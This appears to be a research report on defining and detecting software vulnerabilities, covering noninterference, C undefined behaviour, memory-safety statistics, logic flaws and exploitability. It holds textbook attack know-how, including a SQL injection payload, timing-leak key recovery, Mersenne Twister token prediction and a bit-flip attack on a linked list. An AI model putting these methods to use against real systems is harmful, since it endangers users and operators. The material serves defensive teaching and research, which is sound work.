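This is the idea behind *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer described in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). A program has this property if secret inputs do not affect what the public can observe. *Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (Tiraboschi, Rezk and Rival, 2023) uses a version in which any two runs that start with the same public values, and both finish, must end with the same public values, whatever the secrets were. One of its examples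 has a public variable `i` and a secret variable `priv`. If both start at 0, `i` ends at 0. If `priv` starts at −1 instead, `i` ends at 1. Comparing the two runs proves that the program leaks something about `priv`, which neither run shows on its own.

Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called properties of this kind, which belong to a program's whole set of runs, *hyperproperties*. Robust reachability is another example, since one run that reaches the bug doesn't show what would happen with a different *x*. In Heartbleed, a single run can show that OpenSSL read past the end of a message, but showing that the reply depended on a private key would take two runs with different keys.

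Noninterference requires someone to specify which variables are secret. Tiraboschi and colleagues define a program as its code paired with a list of its public variables. Changing the list can make a secure program insecure even when the code stays the same.

The strict definition also rules out many useful programs. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else, so it fails the test even though it works correctly. The standard definition also assumes that an attacker can observe and analyse the output without limit. *Abstract noninterference*, the subject of the survey *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013), allows for weaker attackers, who might see whether a number is positive but not its exact value. The more precisely an attacker can analyse the output, the less information the program can keep secret, so someone has to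 specify the attacker's abilities as well as the secrets.

### Errors that an attacker can't trigger

The same method of comparing two runs can show whether an attacker has any influence over a crash. In *Sound Abstract Nonexploitability Analysis*, Parolini and Miné (2023) call a program *nonexploitable* if changing the user's input, while keeping the starting memory and random numbers the same, can never change whether the run ends in an error.

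A program that divides 1 by a number the user types is exploitable in this sense, because typing 0 makes it fail. If the number is random and the user cannot influence it, the program is nonexploitable, even though it sometimes fails. A program that always divides 1 by 0 is also nonexploitable, since no input makes a difference, but its bug is robustly reachable because every user input leads to it. The definitions differ because exploitability requires the attacker's input to affect whether the error occurs, whereas robust reachability only requires an input that reliably leads to the error.

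Their definition correctly classifies the 16-byte routine with a compiled-in table as exploitable when a remote user can make the program load the bad entry, because the user's request decides whether the error happens. Many taint trackers would miss this because they follow data only from one variable to another and ignore whether the user's input decides which branch runs.

Parolini and Miné's tool has to track both kinds of influence and the possible values of each variable at the same time. In one of their examples, a program replaces any user input of zero or less with 1, divides by the result, and then keeps dividing by random numbers. The divisor can be zero, and the user can sometimes influence it, but never when it is zero. A tool that tracked influence and values separately would raise a false alarm.

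The evaluation used 77 programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line utilities. An ordinary analysis had produced 4,715 warnings of possible errors. The new tool proved that an attacker could not trigger 3,498 of them, or 74%, and increased the running time by less than 16%. The proofs depend on the tool's model of C and of where user input enters, but they are stronger evidence than a failure to find an attack.

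Some of the other 1,217 warnings may be false alarms, since the tool reports every error it can't rule out, and nobody had checked these by hand. Even a real error among them might not be a vulnerability, because it would show only that a user can make the program fail, not that they gain anything by it. And because the definition covers only runtime errors, a program that quietly sends a password to a stranger could pass.

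### What has to come from outside the program

None of these definitions can be applied to code without extra information. For robust reachability, someone has to divide the inputs into *a* and *x*. BINSEC's *Welcome to the RSE and QRSE analysis plugin* (2025) describes a version of the software in which the user does this by writing `controlled` next to an input. The page's example is a puzzle that accepts only one 32-bit key. With half the key marked as controlled and the other half as random, the attacker's best chance is 1 in 65,536. Marking both halves as controlled would make success certain without changing the program.

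The formula doesn't determine whether an input belongs to *a* or *x*. In the 16-byte routine, a length byte from a stranger's packet belongs to *a*, so the overflow is robustly reachable. If the byte comes from the administrator's file instead, it belongs to *x*, and the overflow is not robustly reachable because the file might contain a safe length.

The formula doesn't require an attacker. In the doas example, *a* was the configuration file, which an honest administrator writes. Girol and colleagues also used robust reachability to repair *flaky* tests, which pass or fail unpredictably. They searched for a test input that gives the same result every time, which has nothing to do with security. They also had to specify which event the tool should look for. In the canary example, it was a return to an address that the attacker had overwritten. The formula would work equally well for a harmless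 event, such as printing a greeting.

This suggests that much of recognising a vulnerability is general reasoning about programs. Tracing a length through a subtraction, or working out which values can reach a copy, is the same task whether or not anyone is attacking. Some of the outside information is also ordinary programming knowledge. Parolini and Miné made a single list of the C library functions that return user input, such as `getchar` and `recv`, and then analysed all 77 programs without annotating any of them. A programmer who has written network software knows that `recv` returns data from another machine. However, the list is crude because it gives a keystroke from the program's own user the same label as a packet from a stranger.

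The weights in Lacombe and Bardin's method require more specialised knowledge. A programmer could calculate both ranges of copy sizes correctly and still consider the larger overflow more serious. To see why 40 bytes can be more dangerous, they would need to know what lies next to a buffer in memory and what an attacker can do by changing it.

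## Why do memory errors in C and C++ so often become vulnerabilities?

Writing past the end of a buffer can be dangerous in C or C++ because it can change values that the faulty routine never mentions, and the program may keep running with those values. It may then do things that nobody wrote it to do. The effects of most other bugs follow from the source code. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up the wrong column gets the total wrong, along with everything computed from it, but it still only does arithmetic.

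### Operations with no defined result

The C standard defines undefined behaviour as behaviour, after an erroneous or nonportable operation or erroneous data, "for which this document imposes no requirements". Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper for the committee that maintains C, explains the reason with two lines of code:

```c
int a[5];
a[x] = 0;
```

The array has five elements, numbered 0 to 4. If `x` is 42, a language could require the program to stop, report an error or enlarge the array. But the program would then have to check `x` before every access and keep track of the length of every array, which takes time and memory. Java requires these checks, and a bad index raises an error that the programmer can handle. C's designers wanted a fast and simple language, so C requires no check and therefore can't prescribe what happens when an index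 is bad. C++ takes the same approach, and *General principles*, a chapter of the draft C++ standard, imposes no requirements on programs that contain undefined behaviour.

In effect, the programmer promises that `x` will always be in range. Svoboda also describes a program that uses a number entered by the user as the index without checking it. Its behaviour is well-defined until someone enters a number outside the range 0 to 4, so keeping the promise depends on the user. A careful user may enter only valid numbers for years, but an attacker has reason to enter an invalid one deliberately.

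### Errors of place and errors of time

Memory safety is the guarantee that a program accesses memory only within its bounds and only between allocating and freeing it. An access outside the bounds, such as the overflow in the 16-byte routine or Heartbleed's over-read, is a *spatial* error. The effect of an out-of-bounds write depends on what it overwrites. If the next bytes are unused padding, nothing happens. If they hold a price, a customer may pay the wrong amount, and if they record whether the user has logged in, a stranger may get access. If they hold the return address, an attacker may be able to choose what the program does next.

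A *temporal* error is an access at the wrong time, most often a *use after free*. Programs borrow memory from an allocator, which lends it to another part of the program once the first has given it back. The following code gives back a record too early:

```c
struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);
s->is_admin = 0;
free(s);                     /* give the memory back */

char *msg = malloc(len);     /* may receive the same memory */
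read_message(msg, len);

if (s->is_admin) { /* ... */ }   /* may read part of the message */
```

The pointer `s` still holds the old address after the call to `free`. If the allocator has reused that memory for the message, the last line reads some of the message's bytes as the `is_admin` field. Whoever wrote the message may then control whether the program treats the user as an administrator, even though the code only ever sets that field to 0.

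An attacker can also often influence memory layout. Allocators assign addresses partly according to the sizes and order of earlier allocations, and in a server those depend on the messages it receives.

*Software Memory Safety* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how attackers exploit crashes. They feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, a technique called *fuzzing*, until one crashes it. Then they study the code to work out what a specially crafted input could do. In the worst case, such an input lets them take control of the machine. A tester with no interest in security could find the same crash and file it as a reliability problem.

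### Checks that the compiler deletes

Compilers make undefined behaviour more dangerous because, when optimising a program, they can assume that it never performs an undefined operation. For example, C leaves overflow of signed integers undefined, so a compiler can simplify `x * 4 / 4` to `x` for a signed `x`. It can't do so for an unsigned 32-bit integer, because C requires the product to wrap around when it exceeds 32 bits, and a starting value of 2,000,000,000 would come out as 926,258,176.

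The same assumption can remove a safety check. This code, adapted from Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2016), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, is meant to reject lengths that don't fit in a buffer:

```c
/* buf: first byte of the buffer
   buf_end: the address just past its end
   len: an unsigned number */
if (buf + len >= buf_end) return;   /* does not fit */
if (buf + len < buf) return;        /* the sum wrapped */
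/* ... copy len bytes into the buffer ... */
```

Suppose that addresses have 32 bits, so the highest is 4,294,967,295, and that a 1,000-byte buffer starts at address 3,000,000,000. An attacker sets `len` to 2,000,000,000. The sum of `buf` and `len` is too large for 32 bits and typically wraps around to 705,032,704. That is below `buf_end`, so it passes the length check. It is also below `buf`, so the wraparound check should reject it.

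However, C leaves pointer overflow undefined, so gcc, a widely used compiler, can assume that the addition never wraps. Since `len` can't be negative, `buf + len` can then never be smaller than `buf`, so the wraparound check is always false and gcc deletes it. The compiled program accepts a length of two billion for a 1,000-byte buffer.

Wang and colleagues found similar checks in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. A safe version compares the length with the available room and never computes an address outside the buffer:

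```c
if (len >= (size_t)(buf_end - buf)) return;
```

The programmer who wrote the wraparound check had foreseen the attack but misunderstood C, so knowing more about attackers wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

The Linux kernel had a related flaw in 2009 in its tun driver, which lets programs exchange network packets with the kernel through a virtual device. A simplified version of the code looks like this:

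```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;    /* read through the pointer */
if (!tun) return POLLERR;     /* only now test for null */
/* ... later code uses tun to decide where to write ... */
```

The first line *dereferences* the pointer `tun`, meaning it reads the memory `tun` points to. The second line checks whether `tun` is null, the value for a pointer that points to nothing. The check should come first. On most systems this was a minor bug, because a null pointer leads to address zero, which the kernel normally makes inaccessible. The kernel would report an error and terminate the process.

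On some systems, though, an attacker could make address zero accessible. The read would then succeed, but the null check should still have stopped the function before it did any damage. However, gcc treated the earlier dereference as proof that `tun` wasn't null and removed the check, so a local user could gain higher privileges. MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) lists kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected when compiled without `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, an option that makes gcc keep such checks. Two kernels built from the same source code could therefore differ in whether they had the vulnerability.

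Wang and colleagues expressed the compiler's reasoning as a formula. Let *R*(*x*) be true if input *x* makes the program run a certain piece of code, and let *U*(*x*) be true if that piece has undefined behaviour on *x*. The program is well-defined on *x*, written Δ(*x*), if *R*(*x*) implies not-*U*(*x*) for every piece of code in it. An optimiser may delete a piece if no *x* satisfies

*R*(*x*) ∧ Δ(*x*),

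where ∧ means "and". The `return` in the tun code runs only if `tun` is null. The dereference always runs and is well-defined only if `tun` is not null. No pointer meets both conditions, so the compiler may delete the `return`.

The original version of *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, by Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, called code that disappears in this way *optimization-unstable*. The researchers built a tool, Stack, that finds such code by optimising a program twice. The first time, Stack uses the rules that many programmers think C has, in which numbers and pointers wrap around and a null pointer is simply address zero. The second time, it uses the real rules. Code that disappears only under the real rules probably reflects a misunderstanding. Developers confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs that the researchers reported. Stack issued at least one warning for 3,471 of the 8,575 C and C++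 packages it checked in Debian, a Linux distribution.

The study tested compilers released between 2001 and 2014, so its results don't show which checks a current compiler would delete. The practice goes back at least to the 2001 version of gcc, which removed a check for signed overflow. Deleted checks are hard to notice because, as Svoboda explained, developers often test and debug programs at low optimisation levels, where the checks tend to survive, and then release a more heavily optimised version without them.

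An undefined operation can even seem to affect code that runs before it. If a program sets a variable because an index is out of range and then uses the index anyway, the compiler may remove the assignment. C23, the latest C standard, clarifies that visible effects before the undefined operation, such as printed messages, must still occur.

### How many vulnerabilities are memory errors?

Chrome, which is largely written in C++, still has many memory errors. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports 163 memory corruption flaws and 125 use-after-free flaws in one October release. If the two counts don't overlap, they make up 82% of the 353 fixes. The five critical vulnerabilities listed for a September release in Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) were also memory errors. Three were use-after-free flaws, and two were writes or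 overflows beyond a buffer.

The figures for Microsoft conflict. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that memory errors cause 70% of the vulnerabilities with CVE numbers that it fixes each year. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025), a guide published that June by the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave 70% as the figure for 2016 and said it had since fallen to 50%. Microsoft's figure appeared in a post promoting its Surface computers and may be the one from 2016.

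Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory safety errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years as new code moved to memory-safe languages. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, so the drop in share was not just the result of other vulnerabilities becoming more common. Google achieved this reduction by concentrating on new code, without rewriting all its old C and C++ code.

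Much of that new code is in Rust, which checks array bounds and has a compiler that rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. Google had found one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

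A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But if they had missed nine out of ten flaws, the rate would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower than for C and C++. Rust doesn't rule out memory errors entirely, because about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can use operations that the compiler can't verify.

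These figures count memory errors among known vulnerabilities, so they don't measure the chance that a particular memory error is a vulnerability. The share could be high because C programmers make many such errors and researchers have good tools for finding them. Data on what attackers use is better evidence. The NSA and CISA guide cited Google data in which memory errors accounted for three-quarters of the exploits found in real attacks. That suggests the errors are useful to attackers as well as common, although the data includes only detected attacks.

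### A test that needs no attacker

A *sanitizer* is a tool that adds checks to a program so that it reports invalid operations as they occur. AddressSanitizer, which comes with the compilers gcc and clang, puts forbidden zones around buffers and delays the reuse of freed memory. If the program is about to access a forbidden zone or freed memory, it stops and prints the line responsible. Other sanitizers detect signed overflow and similar operations. Valgrind can find many memory errors without recompiling the program, but it slows the program down considerably.

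These tools detect memory errors without modeling an attacker. If the 16-byte routine receives a length of 20, AddressSanitizer reports the overflow whether the length came from a stranger's packet or from a table the developers wrote. The result doesn't depend on what the program protects or who is allowed to do what. Someone who has never read about attacks can run the tool, understand the report and add the missing length check.

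Avoiding undefined behaviour, the rule behind the tools, is also part of ordinary C programming. Undefined behaviour also causes crashes, wrong results and programs that work on one machine but fail on another, so developers have reasons to avoid it even in software that no outsider will ever touch. Vander Stoep's figures fit this view, since Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. But Rust has other features that may reduce mistakes, so the difference can't be attributed to memory safety alone.

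CMU SEI's *Undefined Behavior*, part of a secure-coding guide from Carnegie Mellon University, matches the C standard's list of undefined behaviours with coding guidelines. Its descriptions are direct quotations from the standard, so a programmer could learn the list without the security guide.

In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argued that even experienced developers of GNOME, a Linux desktop, can't reliably write secure code in C and C++. Sanitizers help only if a test triggers the error. If every test sends the 16-byte routine a length of 16 or less, AddressSanitizer reports nothing. Fuzzing makes it more likely that a test will include a dangerous length, and it doesn't require developers to reason about attackers either.

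### Where the rule overcounts

Treating all undefined behaviour as a vulnerability would raise many false alarms. The C standard's list includes a source file that doesn't end with a new line, which is of no use to an attacker. Stack issued warnings for 40% of the Debian packages it checked, but Wang and colleagues did not show that attackers could exploit the code in all of them. An attacker could not exploit most of the possible errors in the command-line utilities that Parolini and Miné analysed.

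Even a real error may be harmless in one setting and serious in another. Wang and colleagues described a database query that divides the most negative 64-bit number by −1, which causes a signed overflow. The Postgres database server handled the query without trouble on 32-bit Windows but crashed on 64-bit Windows, where anyone allowed to send it queries could have interrupted service for everyone else.

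The risk from the tun flaw also depended on which kernel a system ran and who could open the tun device. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2009-1897*, only one kernel in the company's products, a beta version, had the flaw, and administrators could mitigate it by letting only root open the device.

The one memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Android's default allocator places inaccessible *guard pages* next to large blocks of memory. The overflow ran into one and crashed the program before any memory was corrupted. Vander Stoep wrote that this made the flaw non-exploitable, but Google still gave it a CVE number, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority. Some Android devices use a different allocator, so guard pages might not have protected every phone. Google found the flaw before it reached a public release.

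Treating every memory error as dangerous can be sensible when fixing it takes less work than finding out whether an attacker could exploit it. This approach is less useful for deciding what to fix first, and it doesn't help with vulnerabilities in code that handles memory correctly. Those vulnerabilities now make up more than 80% of the total on Android.

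## Which vulnerabilities look like correct code?

A program can show one customer's bills to another while performing only valid operations, so a sanitizer will not report the flaw. MITRE's glossary covers some flaws of this kind under "business logic", a term that MITRE discourages in its catalogue. People need to know an application's rules to recognise these flaws, and automatic tools may miss them because the code produces no clear errors or undefined behaviour.

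The four examples below come from an imaginary billing website written in Python, a memory-safe language. In each one, the code runs as written.

### A missing ownership check

```python
@login_required                  # turn away anyone not logged in
def show_invoice(invoice_id):    # the number comes from the web address
    return db.find_invoice(id=invoice_id)
```

Customers see a list of their own invoices, and clicking on one sends its number to this function, which returns the right invoice. But a customer can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read someone else's. The fix is one more condition:

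```python
    return db.find_invoice(id=invoice_id, owner=current_user.id)
```

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar example and points out that the first version would be correct in an application where users share all invoices. A reader must know the intended access rule to see the flaw, and every application defines that rule differently. The paper writes the rule as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*.

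In November 2025, a flaw of this general kind in OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for scientific conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

A check can also be present but wrong. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes a request to delete data guarded by a plausible but inadequate condition. A language model found no authorisation flaw in the code, and when the researchers asked whether the code restricted deletion, the model cited that condition.

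Duarte and colleagues tested several tools on 30 published access-control flaws. CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for patterns written in advance, found none of them, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. An AI agent with general instructions to audit the code found three. The same model found 19 when the researchers' system had it examine every route (an address at which the application accepts requests) and work out what each one should guarantee. A model can therefore often infer the access rule from the rest of the application, such as from an "owner" field on each invoice. But the inference can be wrong, and a second model confirmed only 51% of the system's findings.

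### SQL injection

```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
         + "' AND pw = '" + password + "'")
```

This code builds a database query that looks for a user with the given name and password. Piessens (2021), in *Software Security Knowledge Area*, shows what happens if a visitor enters `John' --` as the name and leaves the password empty. The database receives this:

```sql
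SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'John' --' AND pw = ''
```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, and in SQL two hyphens start a comment. The database therefore ignores the password check and returns John's account.

The Python code joins pieces of text correctly. To see the flaw, a reader must know how a second interpreter, the database, parses the result. Piessens attributes such flaws to programmers who leave the intended structure of the output implicit. A *parameterised query* makes the structure explicit by sending the values separately, so the database never treats them as commands:

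```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pw = ?",
           (name, password))
```

The same mistake is possible whenever one program writes text for another to interpret. In cross-site scripting, for example, a site puts one visitor's text in a web page, and another visitor's browser runs it as a program.

Injection often has a harmless symptom too. For example, a customer called O'Brien can't log in because the apostrophe breaks the query. A programmer who fixes that bug with a parameterised query also removes the vulnerability, perhaps without thinking about attackers.

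### A comparison that leaks its secret

Suppose that other companies' software can use the billing site by sending a secret 16-byte key.

```python
def same_key(secret, guess):
    if len(secret) != len(guess):
        return False
    for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
        if a != b:
            return False         # stop at the first difference
    return True
```

The function gives the right answer for every pair of keys, and stopping at the first difference is normally good practice because it saves time. But it also makes the function run slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, compared with up to 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, without the timing information. The timing differences are tiny, so the attacker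 has to repeat each guess many times to average out the noise, and a busy network may hide them altogether.

A safe version always compares all 16 bytes. This looks wasteful, so a colleague who doesn't know the reason might optimise it and reintroduce the flaw.

Piessens calls this kind of leak a *side channel*. It carries information through effects that the programming language doesn't specify, such as running time or power consumption. To find one, a reader must know how the hardware behaves and what an outsider can measure. Some side channels require much more hardware knowledge than this example. For instance, a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, and one program can learn something about another on the same machine from these copies. A formal test such as noninterference can detect a timing leak only if its model of the program includes time.

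### A predictable session token

```python
import random

def new_session_token():
    return f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"
```

After a customer logs in, the site gives their browser a token to send with every request instead of the password. Anyone who has the token can act as that customer.

The tokens look random and practically never repeat. However, Python's `random` module generates its numbers with the Mersenne Twister, an algorithm whose internal state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each. Each token reveals four outputs, so an attacker who collects 156 tokens in a row can reconstruct the state and calculate the next customer's token. The function `secrets.token_hex(16)` produces a token of the same length from the operating system's source of unpredictable numbers.

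To see the flaw in code that uses predictable random numbers, a reader must know what an adversary can predict and what the numbers are for. The `random` module is suitable for shuffling a playlist. MITRE's glossary similarly compares choosing a greeting at random with generating a cryptographic key. The required quality of randomness depends on the use, whereas a buffer overflow is always incorrect.

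### What tests and textbooks reveal

| Flaw | Knowledge needed | Would ordinary functional tests reveal it? | Does ordinary programming material teach that knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | Who may see which records in this application | Only if a test logs in as one user and requests another's record | It teaches how to write such checks, but the rule comes from the application |
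| SQL injection | How the database parses the finished query | Sometimes, for example with the name O'Brien | It teaches SQL syntax, but coverage of injection is uneven |
| Leaky comparison | That running time depends on the secret and outsiders can measure it | No, because every answer is correct | It teaches that stopping early saves time, but probably seldom that this can leak a secret |
| Predictable token | That past outputs can reveal future ones | No, because the tokens are valid and different | Partly, since Python's documentation warns against using `random` for security |

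Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often working code is insecure. They gave six AI coding agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent's code passed both the functional and security tests on only 25%.

In one task, an agent had to write code that imports archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. The agent used the parser's default settings and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the default parser creates any type of object named in an uploaded file.

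The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They accepted a set of functional tests only if the original, vulnerable code passed it, which excluded any flaw those tests would have caught. The security tests also have limits. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that tests based on prepared attacks give only an upper bound on security, because they can't cover every malicious input.

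Textbooks teach little about injection. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) cites an analysis of the seven database textbooks used at 44 leading American computer science departments. Five of the seven, used at 30 of the departments, didn't mention SQL injection. *XSS for the Masses* (2022) reports that some database textbooks even printed injectable code as an example of a correct query. Yet injection may be the best taught of the four flaws. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (2024) found that most of the studies that named an attack dealt with injection. The textbook analysis is seven years old, and programmers also learn from documentation and online tutorials.

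### The CWE Top 25

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) is the latest edition of an annual ranking of weakness types by how common and severe they are. It draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The table below groups the 25 types. The last column gives each group's total number of vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used.

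| Group | Weakness types | Number of types | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Out-of-bounds write, out-of-bounds read, use after free, three kinds of buffer overflow | 6 | 39 |
| Injection | Cross-site scripting, SQL, operating-system command, other command, code | 5 | 40 |
| Access control | Missing authorisation, incorrect authorisation, improper access control, missing authentication, user-controlled key | 5 | 16 |
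| Other flaws in valid code | Cross-site request forgery, path traversal, dangerous file upload, deserialization, information exposure, server-side request forgery | 6 | 26 |
| Unclear | Null pointer dereference, improper input validation, unlimited resource allocation | 3 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 25 types can occur in code that performs no invalid operation, while six are memory errors. The memory group follows MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization*, which leaves out null pointer dereferences. Including them would make it seven. The other groupings are a matter of judgement.

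Counting types is also a crude measure, because the result depends on how finely MITRE divides them. Until 2024, MITRE merged many detailed types into broader ones. It stopped for the 2025 list, so the three kinds of buffer overflow appeared as separate entries.

Missing authorisation ranks fourth, but none of its vulnerabilities in the data are in the KEV catalogue. Attackers may still be exploiting them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) notes that attacks on authorisation may be hard to detect without knowledge of the application. For example, a request for invoice 1042 looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a stranger.

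MITRE's Top 25 list of software weaknesses has no entry for timing leaks or predictable random numbers, and neither does its list of the next 15, *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2026). These flaws may be rare, or researchers may seldom notice them.

### Lists instead of objectives

Piessens's software security chapter in the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a reference work from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why practitioners rely on lists of flaw types. In principle, software is secure if it meets its *security objective*, which is similar to a security policy. A social network's objective might be that only a user's friends can see the user's pictures, that nobody can like a post twice, and that the service is available more than 99.9% of the time.

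But most software has no precise, explicit security objective, so practitioners try to avoid known types of bug that attackers can use to disrupt a program severely. These bugs are likely to violate whatever objective the software has. For example, a billing site shouldn't let visitors rewrite its database queries, whatever its privacy policy says.

Lists of known flaws help much less with ownership checks. A reviewer can learn from the CWE catalogue's entry to check that each user is entitled to each record, but not which users are entitled to which records. Piessens acknowledges that the lists are only weakly linked to a system's real objective. A listed flaw may do no harm because another defence blocks it, and a program with no listed flaws may still fail to meet its objective.

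The lists cover many of the vulnerability types that attackers exploit. Zorz (2026) reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5% of entries in the KEV catalogue belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Developers keep making the same mistakes even though the lists are public.

### Specialist knowledge or a suspicious habit?

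Learning the known flaw types may give programmers specialist knowledge that general programming experience can't replace, or it may be a way to remember one rule, which is to assume that someone has chosen the input to cause harm.

SQL injection fits the rule well. A programmer who knows SQL and asks what a hostile visitor might type may well think of a quotation mark. The rule also helps with ownership checks. MITRE's *CWE-639* contains an invoice example much like the one above, in which the developer used a parameterised query but "has not considered all of the possible values of id". The developer protected the query against injected SQL but forgot that an attacker could submit another customer's invoice number. Still, suspicion only leads a programmer to ask whether a customer may see invoice 1042. Answering that requires knowing the business, which security training doesn't teach either.

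The rule is much less useful for the other two flaws because they involve no unusual input. The attacker sends ordinary wrong keys to the comparison function and collects session tokens by logging in normally. A programmer would have to assume that outsiders measure everything and know every algorithm, and would also need to know that running times and past tokens contain usable information. These facts come from computer architecture and mathematics, but few programmers would connect them to a login page unless they had learned about such attacks.

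Programmers can also avoid some flaws without specialist knowledge or suspicion. *BREW* (2015), which presents a deliberately breakable website for teaching, distinguishes training students to think like hackers from giving them rules for writing secure code. Someone who always uses parameterised queries because a teacher said to will avoid SQL injection even without understanding it. But the developer in MITRE's example used a parameterised query, and the code still showed customers each other's invoices.

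Wu and colleagues repeated the 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks that passed both sets of tests rose from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16 to 17 percentage points for two other models, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three of the models were therefore able to write secure code more often than they did without the request. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the secure ones more often included planning and testing for the unstated security requirement.

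The reminder helped most with flaws that have a technical defence. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserialization. They stayed near the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery, where the programmer has to decide which data to withhold or which addresses the server must not contact. We would expect this result if models cannot work out a missing policy from suspicion or a list of flaw types.

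The experiment can't show whether the models that improved did so by recalling known types of security flaw or simply by considering hostile input. The words "secure" and "vulnerabilities" in the added sentence could have prompted either. A reminder to expect harmful input, without any security terms, would be a better test.

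## How reliably can anyone judge whether a bug is exploitable?

Finding a flaw is often easier than working out what an attacker could do with it. Experts and tools have judged harmless bugs to be exploitable and exploitable bugs to be harmless. Showing that a bug is harmless is harder than showing that it is dangerous, for reasons the security researcher Thomas Dullien explained in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

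### States that nobody intended

Dullien starts with the program the developers meant to write. It has a set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another according to fixed rules. The real program imitates this ideal one on a computer, whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the ideal program has states. Some combinations represent an intended state, and others occur briefly on the way from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*.

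A bug can put a program into a weird state, in which it often keeps running and applies its normal operations to data they weren't designed for. Each further input then acts like an instruction for a computer that nobody meant to build, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. An exploit is a program for that machine that breaks one of the original program's security rules. Exploit writers had used the term "weird machine" for years, as Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* records, but mostly without a precise definition.

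Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends a password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security rule is that an attacker can't do better than guess among about 4.3 billion possible passwords. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and assumed an unusually powerful attacker who could pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory.

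One version uses linked lists, in which each record holds a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker stores and removes pairs until one of their own records sits just before the victim's in memory.
2. They flip one bit in the address that leads to their own record, so that it points one cell too far. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password.
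3. The attacker sends that "password". The server deletes what it takes to be the matching record, and in doing so overwrites the victim's password with the address of the next free record, which is 12.
4. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

Apart from the flipped bit, the server ran its usual code normally, so a defence that stops attackers from diverting a program to other code would not have prevented the theft.

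The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, which contains no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proved that flipping a bit there gives an attacker almost no advantage. Changing one bit of a stored password, for example, has the same effect as removing the pair and storing a slightly different one, which anyone who knows the password can already do. An attacker who couldn't flip bits could imitate any such attack with at most 10,000 extra messages. Both versions do the same job, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how the programmer stored the data.

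### Why "not exploitable" is the harder claim

Let *w* be a sequence of inputs that an attacker could send, including those that trigger the bug. The two claims are then:

- Exploitable: ∃*w*, the program breaks a security rule when it receives *w*.
- Not exploitable: ∀*w*, the program breaks no security rule when it receives *w*.

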